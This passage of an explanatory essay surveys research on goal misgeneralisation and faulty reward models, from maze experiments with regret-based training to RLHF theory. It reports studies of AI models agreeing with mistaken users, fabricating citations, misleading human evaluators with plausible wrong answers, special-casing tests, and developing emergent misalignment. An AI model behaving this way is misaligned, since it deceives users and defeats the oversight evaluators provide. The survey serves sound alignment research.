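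Each maze is a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls, and an episode lasts at most 128 steps.

In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns 1 point for reaching the cheese. The cheese is in the top-left corner in ordinary levels and can be anywhere in distinguishing levels. The proxy goal is to reach the corner.

In Cheese on a Dish, the reward is again for the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach a dish. The cheese lies on the dish in ordinary levels and usually somewhere else in distinguishing ones. Reaching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first gets no reward. The two objects would otherwise be interchangeable, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish more conspicuous. The mouse's input is a stack of grids, each marking the position of one thing. Six of the grids mark the dish, and only one marks the cheese.

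In Keys and Chests, which is more complicated, the mouse earns a point for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that treats keys as valuable in themselves makes long detours to collect keys it can't use. The proxy is a tendency to overvalue keys. The line between ordinary and distinguishing levels is only approximate, because a layout might happen to put all the keys on the way to the chests.

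For each maze, the researchers varied the share α of distinguishing levels from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 for comparison. They trained agents with domain randomisation (a standard method that uses a fixed mixture of levels), PLR⊥ or ACCEL, and tested them all on distinguishing levels. Each method used 200 million learning steps in the cheese mazes and 400 million in Keys and Chests. Under PLR⊥ and ACCEL, the environment-design methods, agents also played levels without learning from them, so these runs took about twice as long.

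### What happened

Ordinary training on a fixed mixture produced agents that pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, 1% was enough to prevent this, and in CoinRun 2% had been enough.

The failing agents did well on ordinary levels, so they were not simply bad at mazes. On distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored this behaviour separately, with a reward for the proxy goal that they never used in training.

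The environment-design methods generally needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them generalised correctly at α = 0.01, and some did so at lower values. PLR⊥ with the max-latest estimate was the least robust overall. ACCEL with the true maximum generalised correctly in all three mazes at every positive α, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000.

A run of 200 million steps contains about 6,100 learning cycles. At 256 mazes per cycle, ordinary training would use about 1.6 million levels, of which only about 16 would be distinguishing at α = 0.00001. ACCEL drew about as many new levels from the generator, so it too would have started with roughly 16 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training used each of them once, while ACCEL kept them, copied them and trained on the copies until the mouse's regret fell.

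The levels the adversary chose support this explanation. They included a higher share of distinguishing levels than the underlying mixture did in every case except ACCEL and PLR⊥ with the max-latest estimate in Keys and Chests.

Longer ordinary training helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, at α = 0.001, ordinary training gradually stopped producing the wrong behaviour after 200 million steps, as expected if more training brings average reward closer to its maximum. The gains diminished at lower values of α, and even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the environment-design methods achieved in 200 million. These results give little reason to expect that maximising average reward would remove the wrong behaviour at those values, though it might with unlimited computing time.

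The same maze also gives some evidence on how likely the proxy is, which the averaging theorem does not determine. When the dish appeared in one grid instead of six, so that it was no more conspicuous than the cheese, every method was fairly robust even at small α, so rare distinguishing levels do not make a proxy inevitable. Extra grids made ordinary training much more likely to produce a dish-seeking mouse, but they hardly changed how often the adversary chose distinguishing levels. In this task, ordinary training failed mainly when something else already favoured the proxy, and regret-based training was more robust to that bias.

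None of the methods produced a perfectly robust agent. For Cheese in the Corner, the researchers tested one trained agent per setting in 122 copies of the same maze that differed only in the cheese's position. The more advanced methods handled more positions, but some agents still failed at isolated ones. An agent can have a high average on distinguishing levels and still have high regret on a few of them, which minimax regret is supposed to rule out.

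### Why Keys and Chests went wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimate did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this to the estimate of the best reward. When there are only three chests, the mouse rarely opens several by luck, so the best reward recorded is often well below what the level allows. Lucky runs are much more common with ten chests.

A made-up example shows how this can reverse the ranking. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, because each chest needs a key. Suppose it opens two on average in an ordinary level and one in a distinguishing level. Ignoring the small penalty for delay, its true regrets are 1 and 2, so the adversary should prefer the distinguishing level. But if the mouse has at some point opened all three chests in the ordinary level and never more than one in the distinguishing level, the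 estimated regrets are 1 and 0, so the adversary keeps the ordinary level and drops the other.

ACCEL then makes the error worse because it copies the levels that remain in the buffer, so a mistaken preference for ordinary levels produces more of them. PLR⊥, which can't make copies, was affected less. Ordinary training doesn't rely on an estimate, so it at least keeps the share of distinguishing levels unchanged. ACCEL solved the same task when it used the true maximum, so the failure came from the estimate rather than the minimax objective.

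*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem with the usual estimates of regret. It tested them on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, with the robot's success rates spread evenly from almost never to almost always. The estimates tracked the robot's success rate rather than its regret, so training spent much of its time on levels the robot had already mastered. Training on true regret worked well where the researchers could calculate it.

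They suspect that the robot's critic was inaccurate because the robot saw only a small part of its surroundings. The max-latest estimate measures the model's current reward directly instead of using a critic, so a bad critic can't explain the failure in Keys and Chests. Together, the two studies found problems with both parts of the regret estimate, the reward the model can expect and the best reward available.

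### What the method requires

The adversary must be able to reach distinguishing levels. At α = 0, PLR⊥ never samples one, and ACCEL never generates one if its edits can't change a level's type, so both fail like ordinary training. To test whether better edits would help, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried a version of ACCEL whose edits could also move the cheese to a random place, or swap the numbers of keys and chests. With either estimate of regret, this version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels even at α = 0. They conclude that ACCEL can prevent goal misgeneralisation even when the original training levels include no distinguishing ones.

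The details of the edits matter. In a weaker version, each edited copy became a distinguishing level only with probability α and otherwise became an ordinary one. This version could in principle create distinguishing levels whenever α was above zero, even if it had none to start with, but it did worse than the main version because it kept losing the ones it had already found. At α = 0.001, an edit to a distinguishing level would produce an ordinary one 999 times out of a thousand.

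To make the successful edits, someone had to decide to vary the cheese's position, but no one had to know that the mouse was drawn to the corner. That decision is easy in a maze with a handful of parts. For the assistant, the matching edit would change what the user claims to believe, and a developer who thinks of it is already close to identifying the proxy. A developer who only changes the topic or spelling of prompts from correct users would never create a prompt from a mistaken user.

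Distinguishing levels can help even if they cover only part of the maze. In another experiment, these levels placed the cheese only within a small region around the corner, while the test placed it anywhere. The environment-design methods still favoured the distinguishing levels and sometimes generalised correctly to the whole maze, whereas ordinary training did badly for every size of region. Theorem 2 doesn't guarantee this success, because it applies only to levels that the adversary can choose.

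Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect the search to improve as AI systems do, because a more capable system could serve as a more capable adversary. In the mazes, better search and better estimates generally came with greater robustness, but the researchers supplied those improvements themselves and knew the exact rules of each game.

The method also requires a correct reward on distinguishing levels. This is trivial in the mazes, where the game awards a point when the mouse reaches the cheese. For an assistant, suppose the reward model gives 0.9 to an answer that agrees with a mistaken user and 0.6 to one that corrects them. An assistant that agrees then has no regret, and one that corrects the user has a regret of 0.3. The adversary would select prompts from mistaken users because the honest assistant has high regret on them, and training would teach it to agree.

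## The view that faulty reward models are the larger problem

On one view, most proxy goals in RLHF come from faulty reward models, such as one that scores agreeing with a mistaken user at 0.9 and correcting the user at 0.6. The trained model pursues whatever the reward model overrates, and changing how often each kind of prompt appears in training would not fix this.

The last point also holds under a KL penalty, because the optimal probability of each answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how common the prompt is. With λ = 0.1, the 0.3 difference between those two scores multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20. An assistant that starts out correcting mistaken users half the time would end up agreeing with them about 95% of the time. Making such prompts a hundred times as common would only make the assistant reach that rate sooner.

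### Low average error and high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough error in the reward model guarantees low regret for the trained model, but that for any fixed error, some realistic training data still allow high regret.

In an online summary of the work, Lukas Fluri defines the error as the average of |r̂ − r| over the reward model's training data, divided by the range of true rewards, where r is the true reward of an answer and r̂ is the reward model's score. Regret here covers all prompts together and ranges from 0 for the best possible model to 1 for the worst. For an error e and a regret limit L, the data are safe if every reward model with an average error of at most e leads to a language model with regret below L.

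The reassuring result requires the data to give every possible pair of prompt and answer some positive probability. The data are then safe if

e < (1/√2) · c · D_min · L

where D_min is the probability of the rarest pair and c is a factor, never above 1, that depends on the task. The bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a cleverer proof could not relax it much. For text it is hopelessly strict. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ different sequences of 20 words, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁶⁰, and no reward model will have an error that small.

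The negative result applies when a bad model, with regret of at least L, gives answers that together make up less than a share e of the data. A reward model can then give those answers the top score and match the true reward everywhere else. It is wrong on less than a share e of the data, by at most the full range of rewards, so its average error is below e even though the bad model gets the highest possible score.

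Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are more than a hundred styles, at least one must make up less than 1% of the data, whatever data the developer collects. A reward model could give that style the top score and still have an average error below 1%.

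A KL penalty does not restore the guarantee. The theorem for RLHF has two conditions. The starting model must give every answer some positive probability, and for every prompt there must be at least one bad answer that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to give. "Bad" means that its true reward is below

(1 − L) · (best reward for the prompt) + L · (worst reward for the prompt).

Under these conditions, a reward model can predict people's choices between the starting model's answers with arbitrarily high accuracy, yet the language model that maximises its score under the penalty can still have a regret of at least L. The theorem holds for every mix of prompts, so a developer can't avoid this result by weighting prompts differently.

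An example shows why the penalty fails. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, an answer with a made-up citation earns 0, and the starting model makes up a citation once in a million answers. With λ = 0.1, the optimal model will make up citations in 90% of its answers if the reward model scores such answers 1.6 points above correct ones, because exp(1.6/0.1) is about 9 million. The reward model is then wrong by 2.6 points on one answer in a million, so its average error is 0.0000026. If the starting model made up citations only once in a billion answers, the reward model would have to score those answers 3.3 instead of 2.6 to have the same effect, but its average error would be about 800 times smaller. An overrated bad answer is therefore harder to notice when the starting model produces it less often.

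These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model is enough for the data to count as unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. Fluri expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. The theorem about averaging over prompts is also a worst-case result.

### Rare comparisons lose weight twice

Training a reward model also minimises an average loss, taken over comparisons. Suppose that one comparison in a thousand involves a mistaken user, and that the contractors choose the correction over agreement 90% of the time. A reward model that learns this has an average loss of 0.33 on those comparisons. One that instead predicts that people will choose agreement 90% of the time has an average loss of 2.08. Averaged over the whole data set, the difference is less than 0.002.

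It is easy to miss that a reward model gets preferences backwards when the user is mistaken. If a perfect reward model could predict the other choices only 73% of the time, its average loss would be about 0.58, and this error would raise the loss by 0.3%. A test set of 10,000 comparisons would contain about ten with a mistaken user, and the error would lower the reward model's accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points.

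Reinforcement learning then averages over prompts, so the same rare cases lose weight a second time. This is an inference from the two formulas, which don't show how large the effect is in practice. The two effects can also work against each other. If the reward model scores agreeing with mistaken users above correcting them, slow learning on those users' prompts helps an assistant that started out correcting them to keep doing so. Giving those prompts more weight only during reinforcement learning removes that protection, so developers have to first give more weight to the corresponding comparisons used to train the reward model.

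An answer can be rare even when the prompt is common. If the starting model makes up a citation once in a million answers to a prompt, only about two in every million pairwise comparisons on that prompt will include a made-up citation.

### Very large errors

How well a KL penalty can limit the damage depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

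In one heavy-tailed case, the starting model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, so scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the starting model, gains at least 10 points of average score for a divergence from the starting model of only about 0.15. Answers that score above a million are far rarer, but giving them once in 100,000 times adds the same 10 points and reduces the divergence to about 0.0003. In a light-tailed case, where the probability of a score above t is exp(−t), the divergence would be about 10 for both models.

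With heavy-tailed errors, a model can therefore get an enormous score with almost no penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. But they also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

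Researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of tens of thousands of text samples looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text with extreme scores. A model that used the best text from this search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points, at a divergence of more than 13.

So the catastrophic case looks unlikely for these reward models, but the reassuring theorem may not apply to them either, because in practice their errors don't seem to be independent of the true value. Developers can rule out heavy tails by limiting scores, but this doesn't remove ordinary bias. A reward model limited to scores between 0 and 1 can still give 0.9 for agreement and 0.6 for correction.

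### Over-optimisation

Ordinary errors in a reward model also do more damage the more a developer optimises a language model against it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimised language models against these reward models, and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell, an effect they called over-optimisation.

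If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning follows

d · (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance, none of it is left. By the test that Langosco and colleagues propose, this is reward misspecification.

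Training a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that do this, and reports that the same formula fits them, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The achievable gain grew roughly in proportion to

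√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. By this formula, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence. If data are the limiting factor, doubling the gain means going from, say, a thousand comparisons to a trillion. However, the theory behind the formula assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. Comparisons aimed at a reward model's known weaknesses might achieve more.

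In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall of the true reward geometrically. They describe each possible agent by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible agents form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction in which agents score higher on it. Training moves the agent in the direction of the faulty reward. While the agent is inside the solid, the true reward also rises if the faulty direction is less than 90 degrees from the true one. Once the agent reaches a face, it can only slide along that face, which may lower the true reward.

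If a reward model favours both correctness and a confident tone, training might at first increase both in an assistant's answers. Once the assistant has no more knowledge to draw on, it can raise its score only by sounding more confident.

In experiments on small simulated tasks, Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward fell below an earlier peak in 19.3% of cases. The figure depends on how they generated the faulty rewards, so it is not an estimate for RLHF. But the experiments do show that optimising a wrong reward often causes no such fall.

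### More convincing but not more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF can train language models to fool people as well as reward models. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with either a reward model made for this task or a general one based on users' preferences between chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest unit tests. This automatic reward was also faulty, because a program can pass two easy tests and fail the rest.

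The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, but the evaluators approved more of the outputs and made more mistakes.

| Set-up | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
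|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the model made up more plausible evidence for wrong answers. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on the correct reward, which they gave only for right answers and for programs that passed all the tests. Correctness improved, and evaluators approved wrong outputs much less often than after training on the faulty rewards. This comparison is the study's most direct evidence that the faulty rewards caused the misleading behaviour.

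However, a later review of the code casts doubt on how much the study shows about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

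Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its score rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the lost accuracy, but perhaps not all of the original result. They tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defend the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

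Both studies suggest that a model learns to persuade when its reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. They differ on how often real training uses such a reward. Where it does, the fault affects most prompts rather than a rare few, and weighting the prompts differently would not help.

### When both faults occur

A faulty reward model doesn't rule out goal misgeneralisation. The same assistant might agree with users about medicine because the reward model overrates agreement there, and about boiling points because mistaken users were too rare in training. For any one prompt, the two causes can be separated on paper. Let y* be the truly best answer and ŷ the answer with the highest score under the reward model. Then, leaving the KL penalty aside,

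true regret = [r(y*) − r(ŷ)] + [r(ŷ) − E[r(y)]].

The left bracket is the harm from the reward model's error, which would remain even if training worked perfectly. The right bracket is the effect of incomplete training, after which the model still does not give ŷ every time.

Suppose again that correcting a mistaken user is truly worth 0.95 and agreeing is worth 0.1, and that the assistant always agrees. If the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the brackets are 0 and 0.85, and giving these prompts more weight can reduce the regret. If the reward model ranks agreement first, the brackets are 0.85 and 0, and more weight doesn't help. For a different assistant that still corrects half of its mistaken users despite the faulty reward model, the brackets are 0.85 and −0.425, and more weight would increase the regret.

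Only an experiment with a correct reward can show which case applies. In the maze experiments, the reward was correct, but agents still learned proxy goals when distinguishing levels were rare. A faulty reward is therefore not necessary for the problem, at least in small agents. Wen and colleagues used a correct reward with language models but did not vary how rare the distinguishing prompts were. To compare the two causes, researchers would have to train the same language model with a correct reward and with a learned one, testing both rare and common distinguishing prompts in each case.

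### Regret computed from a wrong reward

The guarantee for minimax regret assumes a reliable reward. Without one, the relevant quantity is the reward model's largest error on any answer to any prompt. Call it m. The highest score for a prompt is then within m of the best true reward, and the model's average score is within m of its average true reward. The estimated regret can therefore differ from the true regret by up to 2m, and training that brings the highest estimated regret down to ε guarantees only that

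true regret ≤ ε + 2m.

Reward-model training aims for a small average error, but this does not guarantee a small m. In the example of the made-up citation, the average error was 0.0000026 and m was 2.6.

An adversary that searches for high estimated regret can also seek out these errors. In that example, an assistant that always gives the correct answer has an estimated regret of 1.6, although its true regret is zero. On another prompt, the assistant agrees with a mistaken user, and the estimated regret of 0.85 is correct. The adversary would choose the first prompt. If the assistant then happened to make up a citation, training would reinforce the fabrication until the estimated regret fell to zero and the true regret rose to 1. A method like ACCEL could then produce many more such prompts, whereas ordinary training would give each prompt only its usual small weight.

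If reward errors are the larger problem, developers should check and correct the reward before training to minimise the highest regret. Karwowski and colleagues suggest gathering more information about the true reward during training, whenever uncertainty about it starts to matter. They also propose guarding against the worst case over possible true rewards, rather than over situations. Their method assumes that the learned reward is within a known angle θ of the true one, and stops training before further training could lower any reward within that angle.

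In the simulated tasks, this prevented every fall in true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task. If the assumed θ is too small, the protection can fail completely. Developers could estimate θ by asking experts to judge a sample of answers, but a sample with no mistaken users would not reveal that the reward model gets those cases wrong.

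## The view that pretraining decides which goal is learned

Even when the reward is correct, many different models can get nearly the same average reward, so something else must determine which one training produces. For language models, a natural candidate is pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining gives the model a lot of information about instructions and what people want, whereas the CoinRun agent was trained from scratch. If pretraining largely decides which goal a model learns, agents like that one are weak evidence about the effects of RLHF.

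In the mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues, training can't change the balance between a habit of being correct and a habit of agreeing with the user if no training user is mistaken. Whether an assistant starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of correctness or 1 to 99, it earns full reward throughout and finishes with the odds it started with. If very few users are mistaken, a short training run barely changes the odds set by pretraining.

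### Simple goals and familiar ones

Two participants in a summer school on AI alignment suggested in *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that training favours simple goals. A goal that takes few parameters to specify leaves the others free, so the networks that pursue it fill a larger region of the space of possible networks. With three parameters, fixing one leaves a surface of possible networks, while fixing two leaves a line. Training moves through this space in small steps and is more likely to reach a surface than a line. In the game CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" is a simpler goal than "pick up the coin and go to the end".

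They also discuss a game in which an agent collects apples, and shields that protect it from monsters. Monsters were always present during training, and the agent later kept collecting shields even after they were all gone. The goal "collect shields and apples" is simpler than "collect apples, and collect shields while there are monsters". In a third game, agents at first chopped down every tree they could. Unlike in the shield game, the reward favoured the more complicated behaviour, which was to leave enough trees for the forest to regrow, and the agents eventually learned it with continued training.

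The two participants call their idea a guess and ran no experiments. Their idea also gives no clear prediction for RLHF, because what counts as simple depends on what the network can already do. A pretrained model can probably already represent both facts about boiling points and the user's opinion of them, so it may need only a small change to rely on either. One reply to the post proposed that the order in which a network learns things matters more than the size of the regions.

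### Reward strengthens what produced it

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, offers an explanation of why the starting point could matter so much. It concerns policy-gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that most RLHF uses. Turner argues that in these methods, a reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to run again but does not give the model a goal. For example, if a robot is rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up. Training does not strengthen thoughts about reward, because the robot has had none.

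Turner argued against the idea that such training naturally produces a "reward optimiser", an agent that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. One of his arguments, which applies directly to proxy goals, is that selecting agents for high reward selects equally strongly for anything that always goes with it. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects earns as much as one that seeks the goal, so selection favours neither. Turner therefore recommended asking what behaviour past rewards have strengthened, as well as what behaviour would score highest.

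When a user is right, an assistant can produce the correct answer by checking the fact or by repeating the user's opinion. Both earn the same reward, and on Turner's account the reward strengthens whichever process the assistant used. Pretraining determines which process the assistant uses when RLHF begins.

The learned goal may still be a bad one. Turner expected agents to pursue something that had coincided with reward in the past, which could easily be a proxy goal. He wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed pretrained language models. In a note added to the essay in 2025, he conceded that these models have already learned about reward when reinforcement learning begins, so RLHF may well strengthen thoughts about it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* mentions a broader objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for many reinforcement learning algorithms.

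### Learning to cheat from honest answers

If training strengthens the process behind an answer, a model could learn something bad even when every answer it trains on is good. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave it coding problems that each included one incorrect test case. One problem asked for the smallest of three numbers, but its incorrect test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass that test only by treating the case specially, which the researchers counted as a hack.

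They built the training data in three steps:

1. They added a system prompt, an instruction placed ahead of the user's text, that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. With this instruction, it hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones. A language model did most of the checking, and the researchers removed two or three hacks that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
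3. They deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to imitate the examples.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the instruction in place during fine-tuning, hacking became less common.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. Imitating this reasoning without the instruction taught the model to think about the tests unprompted.

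The researchers then trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less, though still more than if the instruction had stayed in place. Whether the same honest answers increased or reduced hacking therefore depended on how the model behaved beforehand, as one would expect if the starting point matters a great deal.

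The experiment is weaker evidence about RLHF, because the models imitated a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model's own outputs are scored, so a correct reward would discourage any hacks it began to produce. The researchers also did not train on the programs without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the reasoning caused the hacking. They think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models exploit tests. They also distinguish the result from goal misgeneralisation, because the training and test problems were of the same kind.

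One commenter questioned how well the result supports Turner's general claim. Training makes a piece of text more likely through whatever parameter change does so most easily. That change may strengthen the computation that originally produced the text, or a different one that produces the same words. In this case the reasoning was part of the text, so the model learned to imitate it directly. When an assistant silently checks a fact before answering, the text contains no reasoning for the model to imitate.

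### Changing the lesson without changing the answers

Developers can use the same effect to keep a model from learning something. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with correct answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. Next, the researchers added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the answers unchanged. When tested without that prompt, the model replied in English, but still often in capitals. Training with a prompt about capitals instead produced a model that replied in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

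In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the researchers added the Spanish instruction to the Spanish half only, the resulting model reliably answered in French.

They propose that the prompt makes the unwanted habit unsurprising. A model given an instruction to speak Spanish already assigns high probability to Spanish, so the examples do little to change how it behaves in general. To test this, they first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to associate one name with capital letters and another with Spanish. Prompts that relied on such a learned association worked as inoculation after this training but not before it. This is some of the most direct evidence that what a model has already learned affects what it learns from new data.

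Tan and colleagues also applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Fine-tuning on insecure code can cause this, and they found that fine-tuning on harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, can too. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the general misbehaviour with all three data sets they tried. With the insecure-code data, a prompt about subtle errors in code also worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

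The method also works on faults that weak supervision produces. In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) inoculated against exploiting tests by adding to training prompts a request for code that passes the given tests and fails on other inputs. Across four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour while largely preserving the wanted skill. Prompts that elicited the behaviour more strongly before training were better at reducing it when used in training, so a developer can compare prompts before starting a training run.

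In the case of the assistant that agrees with users, a developer might add "Always agree with the user" to the training prompts. The developer has to know about the habit to write that prompt, whereas regret-based training does not require anyone to identify the proxy.

Inoculation can also leave the behaviour in place on prompts that a developer does not test. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write insecure code" still made their inoculated models misbehave in general, although it never appeared in the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculated GPT-4.1 models misbehaved under various system prompts, including a benign one.

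### The order of training

The inoculation studies changed the prompt during training. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead changed what the model learned beforehand. They see emergent misalignment as damage to the stable character that a developer's training gives a model, rather than the adoption of a new, evil one. In one experiment, they trained models on 2,000 pairs of article summaries to identify which summary in each pair the model itself had written, then fine-tuned the models on data that causes emergent misalignment.

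For GPT-4.1, this preparation lowered all four of the study's measures of misbehaviour, compared with no preparation. Three other kinds of harmless preparation lowered the average but made at least one measure worse. Training Qwen2.5-32B on correct financial advice before risky financial advice left it more misaligned than training on the risky advice alone. Earlier training clearly affects what a language model learns later, but even sensible-looking preparation can increase misalignment.

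Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such effects systematically by training 298 small maze agents. Each agent sees an 8-by-8 maze as an image. It earns 1 point for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and receives a small penalty for each step that doesn't reach it. Many of the mazes also contain a second object that earns nothing. Some agents train on one goal object for 3 million steps, while others do the same and then train on a second goal for another 3 million.

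In a maze whose only object is a red cross, an agent earns the same reward whether it has learned to go to red things or to crosses. To see what each agent had learned, Brown and Young placed it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects. The set included a colour and two shapes that had never served as goals.

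The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent with the same Bradley–Terry formula that links reward-model scores to human choices. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairs correctly predicted which object it would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure measures how well an agent's choices fit a single ranking. Predicting them from its training history is a separate and harder task.

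Shape usually influenced what the agents sought more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest influence. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. Early goals also persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, even though it got no reward for either in the second stage.

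### Predicting a goal from its history

To predict an agent's choices, Brown and Young imagine that it assigns a value to each feature, such as "red" or "cross", and that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. They simulate how training changes these values. In the simplest case, with one object per maze, training on a goal g raises the goal's value v_g towards a target T. The value of any feature f then changes by

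(T − v_g) · s(f, g) / s(g, g)

where s measures similarity and comes from a table that Brown and Young fitted to the agents' behaviour. The bracket is the amount by which the goal's value still has to rise, and the fraction is the share of that rise that f receives. An easily learned feature receives a large share.

Their fitted table makes it possible to work through an example. Set T to 1, start every feature at zero and let each stage run to completion:

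| Training | Value of "red" | Value of "cross" | Value of "diamond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

In the last row, the agent already values red when it first meets the red cross, so the red cross's value has to rise by only 0.58 to reach the target. Part of that rise goes to "red", and "cross" ends up at 0.25 instead of 0.67. "Diamond" keeps nearly all its value because the second stage never penalises it. The real agents with this history also had a stronger preference for red and a much weaker one for crosses than agents trained only on the red cross.

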